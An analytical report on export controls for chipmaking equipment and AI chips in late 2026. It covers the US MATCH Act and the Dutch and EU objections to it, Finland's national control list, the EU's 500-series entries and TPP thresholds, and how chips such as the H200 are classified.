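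The dispute of late 2026 is again about machines, but this time it comes from Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April by Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues from both parties, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt US-style controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to their companies' products. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), on 22 April.

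| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for covered equipment to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts would lower the de minimis threshold to zero and exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and TSMC. The Senate bill covers all DUV immersion machines and names Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong as restricted buyers. It also restricts SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law.

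Under the House substitute, Commerce could enforce the rules by removing the existing exemptions for allied suppliers or restricting how they use essential US components. The text mentions deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible "chokepoint", and ASML makes its own in California. BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

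Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that sponsors had dropped some restrictions in the substitute after allies and US technology companies objected, but had kept the countrywide restriction on DUV immersion machines. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill.

Supporters then sought to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) predicted that it would go into a package of amendments to the Senate version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle among the committee leaders by agreeing to attach it and two bills on AI chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban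 Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated version keeps the 150-day deadline but softens the Senate's position on servicing. ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. As of 5 December, the bill had not become law.

### The Dutch objection and the EU's reply

The Dutch foreign ministry at first declined to comment on the MATCH Act, a draft US law, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. By June the government was lobbying against it, arguing that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls as a matter of sovereignty. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress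 to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, and several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, quotes Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He said that the EU and its member states had effective controls and no leakage, and that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely with the US on an equal footing.

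The Commission was defending controls that it does not operate. The Netherlands wrote the rules for DUV machines and decides on the licences, so Šefčovič cannot tighten either in return for a concession from Washington. The Commission can offer leverage through trade policy, which is an EU power. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is preparing for a possible trade confrontation. Retaliation would raise the cost to the US, but ASML would still need American parts.

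ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss of about 10% of ASML's forecast 2028 revenue, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). That would be about half of ASML's sales in China if the country's share of revenue stayed at 20%.

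### Whether allied controls leave gaps

The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), saying it would close an "allied gap" in controls on Chinese chipmakers. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast argues that China cannot make advanced chips without these chipmaking tools and probably will not be able to for years.

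The written rules support the claim that there is a gap between US and Dutch controls. US controls can stop almost any American tool from reaching a listed factory, while Dutch controls depend mainly on the model of the machine. ASML needs no licence to sell SMIC a machine that falls below the Dutch technical thresholds, unless the weapons-related catch-all in Article 4 applies.

Servicing is a second difference, and probably the more important one. SMIC made its advanced chips on DUV machines already in China, and those machines need regular maintenance. The Dutch list covers related software and technology, so some updates and repair instructions need a licence. But the EU's separate control on technical assistance, under Article 8, applies to the same weapons-related uses as the general catch-all, so it does not clearly cover an engineer's visit to maintain a machine at a commercial chip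 factory.

An October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited by NTD, found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, equal to 39% of the main suppliers' global revenue. This shows that the combined controls left a very large legal trade. It does not show that the allies were to blame, because three of the five suppliers in the report (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American. The figures also do not separate machines for advanced chips from machines for the simpler chips in cars and appliances, which the controls mostly do not restrict.

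ASML's sales figures are also weak evidence of whether the controls work. China accounted for almost half of its machine sales in the first half of 2024, after the first Dutch controls took effect. Some of these sales filled a backlog of older orders, and Chinese companies were also buying ahead of further restrictions. China's share later fell to about 20%, which could mean that the controls work or that customers had already stocked up.

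Šefčovič's claim that there is no leakage is also hard to check. The Commission's licensing figures do not show how much controlled chipmaking equipment went to China, and no public data link Dutch licences to particular factories. He may also have been answering a different complaint from the American one. Leakage normally means goods that get around the controls, whereas the gap Congress wants to close consists mainly of sales and repairs that the controls allow.

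Whether it should close that gap is also disputed for other reasons. The Dutch parliament's letter raises a plausible concern that a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers and leave ASML with less income to spend on research. The Senate bill partly addresses this by generally covering only equipment that Chinese companies cannot yet supply at comparable quality and in volumes sufficient for 75% of demand, but it covers DUV immersion machines regardless.

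Europeans can also point to Washington's own record. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. According to Faisal, the US still allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China case by case. Asking the Netherlands to refuse machines that might one day make such chips is awkward while the US licenses the chips themselves. But the inconsistency is between Congress and the administration, and the bill's supporters want to restrict chip sales too.

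If the bill became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027. The Dutch government could then ban the machines under Article 9, but it would have to justify the ban on grounds of public security or human rights, not the US deadline. If it did not ban them, BIS would claim the authority to decide, as it did with the NXT:1980i in 2023.

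## AI chips on the Finnish and EU control lists

The Netherlands controlled its chipmaking machines through a national list because any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, can veto a new entry on the international list. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia used its veto to block important controls on emerging technologies. Wassenaar meetings are confidential, so the evidence is second-hand. It includes US Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm briefing, reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022. Still, some of the EU's 2025 amendments came from the 2024 Wassenaar list, according to an official *Change Note Summary* (2025).

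Governments responded with lists of their own. In 2023 Spain listed quantum computers and 3D printers, among other technologies. Lithuania banned exports of a range of goods, from aircraft engines to measuring devices, that could help foreign states wage war on Ukraine. The Commission feared that controls would differ from one member state to another. States did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, and some had no legal power to adopt one. A Spanish company barred from exporting an item could sell it to a customer in another member state, who could then export it legally. If another country challenged a national list at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would also have to defend it, despite having had no say in it.

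The White Paper made four proposals:

| Proposal, January 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add to Annex I the items that member states had supported but Russia and others had blocked | Done in November 2025, with the 500 series |
| Create a senior-level forum for political coordination | Under way, according to the Commission |
| Ask states to consult each other before adopting national lists | Non-binding recommendation issued in April 2025 |
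| Evaluate the Regulation early, in the first quarter of 2025 | Missed; the public consultation opened in July 2026 |

The Council adopted conclusions on the White Paper in spring 2024, and a public consultation drew only 23 replies. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) describes the Commission as "actively moving forward" on all four measures, which overstates progress on the evaluation. Governments showed their views more clearly in what they did next, when they all agreed to a longer common list but kept the licensing decisions for themselves.

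### Finland's list of September 2024

Finland did not wait for a common list. Its national list took effect on 15 September 2024 and covers quantum technology, metal 3D printers, chipmaking equipment and, in entry 3A901.c, AI chips. According to the unofficial English text in Aalto University's *National control list*, a chip needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- it can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting its links to volatile memory;
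- its "total processing performance" (TPP) is 6,000 or more.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In the Finnish list's example, a chip has two processors, each capable of 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. The entry covers graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processors (TPUs), custom chips, and analogue processors, which compute with continuous signals instead of digits.

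Both conditions closely follow the first US entry on AI chips, from October 2022, though its performance threshold was lower, at 4,800. Nvidia got around the data-transfer condition with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that had the computing power of its best model but a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second. The US dropped this condition in October 2023, eleven months before Finland adopted it.

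### The 500 series

On 23 May 2025 the member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission relied on this in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which it adopted on 8 September. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The new list took effect on 15 November.

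The numbers in an Annex I code show where a control comes from. For example, 3A001 comes from Wassenaar and 3A201 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The additional items received numbers in the 500s. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that these were the first items on the EU list that the international groups had not agreed on.

The series also took over part of the Dutch controls. Entry 3B501.f covers deep ultraviolet lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align exposures to within 1.5 nanometres, which puts ASML's newer immersion machines under EU-wide control. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i align exposures less precisely and remain under Dutch national control.

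The Commission's power to do this is doubtful. Article 17 allows it to amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international groups or by ratifying treaties. This wording gives the Commission some support, because it refers to what states have accepted as members rather than to decisions of the groups. The Commission had prepared this argument in the White Paper, where it said it could consider a delegated act if member states confirmed that they had taken on such commitments internationally.

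But Wassenaar works by consensus, and there was no consensus on these items. If a promise among the 27 EU governments is enough, Article 17 hardly limits the Commission, because the governments could add anything they all agreed on. The regulation names no country outside the EU to which they made the promise. Cyprus was not a member of Wassenaar when the Commission wrote the White Paper, so it is hard to see how all 27 could have accepted anything as members. The Commission also acknowledged in the White Paper that, with very limited exceptions, the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the international groups.

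The 500 series has strong political support but is open to legal challenge. A company that was refused a licence for an AI chip could argue in a national court that the entry is invalid, and the EU Court of Justice would have to decide. Ordinary legislation would have been slower but legally safer, and would normally have allowed a qualified majority in the Council to outvote a reluctant government. The Commission's route needed all 27 member states to agree.

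### What the EU entry covers

Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a TPP of 6,000 or more. It has no data-transfer condition. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Manufacturers normally count each of these steps as two operations, so the speed on their data sheets is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters add up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip and use the highest total. They must ignore sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the advertised speed.

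The entry appears to contain a drafting error. In its example, a chip reaches a TPP of 6,000, the EU threshold, with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first figure is right, but the second should be 375 trillion, because 300 × 16 is 4,800, the US threshold. The drafters probably adapted a US example and updated only half of it. This matters for Nvidia's older A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is above the example's 300 trillion, but it gives a TPP of 4,992, which is below the EU threshold. The formula should prevail over the example because it defines TPP, though an exporter would be wise to ask the authority.

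The Commission expanded 3A501 again in Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, the regulation added semiconductor power switches, inductive absolute rotary encoders (which measure the angle of a shaft) and more integrated circuits. *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026) describes the new chips as advanced integrated circuits for advanced computing. Neither summary gives a performance threshold, so exporters of chips with a TPP below 6,000 need to check the regulation itself. Summaries were also unreliable in 2025, when the University of Liège gave programmable logic devices as its example of the new computing chips, although the entry covers GPUs as well.

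The 2026 regulation also depends on a renewal of the Commission's power to amend the list. Parliament and the Council had delegated that power for five years from 9 September 2021, and the Commission adopted the regulation on 14 September 2026, a few days after the period ended. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) seeks a tacit extension, without a vote, for another five years. The report was due nine months before the period ended, but the Commission issued it only in July 2026.

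### One chip under three entries

Nvidia's H200 is a useful test case because the US now licenses some sales of it to China. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit speed is half as high and gives the same TPP.

The US entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

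| Entry | Conditions | H200 | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 3A901.c | TPP of 6,000 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s | At least 15,832; 900 GB/s | Yes |
| EU, 3A501.a.16, as adopted in 2025 | TPP of 6,000 | 15,832 | Yes |
| US, 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 and density of 5.92 | 15,832; 19.4 | Yes |

The Finnish, EU and US entries all clearly cover the H200, but they differ on weaker or modified chips. The H800 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H200 but does not meet the Finnish data-transfer condition, so only the EU and US entries cover it. The A100 is on the US list but, by the formula, not on the EU list.

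The A100 might still need a licence in Finland, because the Finnish definition uses the bit length of an operation's longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and store the result in 32 bits, so a literal reading would give the A100 a TPP of 312 × 32 = 9,984, and its links reach 600 gigabytes per second. It is unclear whether Finland intended this reading.

Both entries remain in force. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs tells exporters to use the EU number whenever the EU entry applies, and the Finnish number only when the Finnish entry alone applies (*Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*). That leaves the Finnish number for analogue chips and a few borderline cases. The ministry's *Export Control News* (2026) reports that the Finnish government proposed a law on 5 November 2026 to remove overlaps with the EU Regulation.

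### What the EU entry changes in practice

Europe makes few AI chips. American companies design most of the leading ones, and TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan. The EU entry therefore matters mostly for re-exports by distributors, server builders and data centre operators. They usually ship chips on circuit boards or inside servers, which have their own entry, 4A507.

Before November 2025, a German distributor sending H200s to China needed US permission under the EAR but no German licence, unless a catch-all applied. If it shipped them without US permission, it broke US law, which German customs does not enforce. Now the same shipment also needs a licence from BAFA, and German customs can stop it at the border. The EU rule also prevents a Finnish exporter from avoiding Finland's national control by exporting chips through another member state.

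Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) describes the update as bringing the EU closer to the United States, which had already adopted many of the same controls. But the EU entry also lets European authorities decide independently. If the United States approves a re-export of H200s to China, BAFA can still refuse it. And if a European company designs a powerful chip without US technology, the entry will apply even if the EAR do not.

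The entry has no exemption for consumer products. By Nvidia's published figures, the processor in its RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, so retailers that ship such cards outside the EU may have to work out whether they need a licence.

The larger uncertainty is how authorities will decide licence applications. The entry requires a licence for an H200 in every member state but gives no guidance on when to grant one, and Finland and Germany are free to treat the same Chinese buyer differently. No figures on these decisions are public yet. The Commission published its 2024 data in June 2026, so at that pace data for 2026, the first full year of AI chip licensing, will not appear until mid-2028.

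### Remote use of chips

A Chinese company can use an H200 without importing it by renting computing power in a foreign data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

EU law has no equivalent. A company in Shanghai that rents an H200 in Frankfurt receives neither the chip nor, normally, the technology to build one. If the data centre's operator gave the company access to listed software or technical documents, that could count as an export, but renting out the computing power would not.

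The Regulation controls technical assistance, which it defines to include "any other technical service". That phrase could perhaps cover rented computing, but the control is limited to the weapons-related uses in Article 4, so it would not cover renting computing to a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot.

European authorities have more influence over who uses AI chips if the chips leave the Union. If a company in Ireland wants to send H200s to its data centre in Malaysia, the Irish authority can ask who will use them and make the licence conditional on excluding certain customers. It has no such opportunity if the chips stay in Dublin. The EU entry therefore gives a Chinese customer who cannot import the chips a reason to rent them in Europe, unless the US rule prevents it.

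### Proposals to go further

Closer coordination has the widest support. The Finnish foreign ministry welcomed the 2025 update because uniform controls are more effective and let companies compete on equal terms. France has also argued for a common approach. In the White Paper, the European Commission cites Laurence Boone, then France's secretary of state for European affairs, who said in 2023 that the EU still had to decide which technologies could be exported and to which countries.

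The Commission wants a stronger role for the Union. Its White Paper points out that member states do not coordinate their positions before meetings of the international groups, and that several do not belong to all of them. The Commission argues that this leaves states with important technologies exposed to pressure from allies that want controls and threats of retaliation from the countries affected. It also raised the possibility of a new legal power to introduce common controls quickly, without passing full legislation or waiting for the international groups. Such a power would settle the legal doubts about the 500 series.

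Many governments have been wary of giving up control, as the recast showed. The sovereignty argument that the Dutch government used against the MATCH Act also applies to Brussels. Controls also cost some countries more than others. If a majority could add items to the list over a government's objections, countries with no chipmaking industry could restrict ASML's sales at little cost to themselves. But the Netherlands might find it easier to resist American demands if it could say that the decision belonged to all 27 member states.

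A common licensing policy would address the gap that the EU entry leaves, but it was not among the White Paper's four proposals. Member states could agree on guidelines for AI chips that set out which buyers to refuse, what conditions to attach to licences and how to treat data centres that rent to others. Each national authority would still decide its own cases, so no decisions would need to move to the Commission. The guidelines would not be binding, but they would make it harder for a buyer to find a lenient authority.

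Businesses have reason to want uniform rules and to fear broader ones. *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update*, by the law firm CMS, describes the 2025 list as a step towards using export controls for economic security, which is a wider aim than keeping goods out of weapons programmes. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that when the Commission opened the consultation on its evaluation of the Regulation, it said changes might be needed to address new security threats while reducing the burden on companies.

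The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* covers the whole Regulation, including the surveillance controls in Article 5. The consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026, with separate surveys for businesses and researchers. The Commission has until September 2028 to report its findings. Any new legal power would then need a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council, a process that took four years for the recast Regulation.
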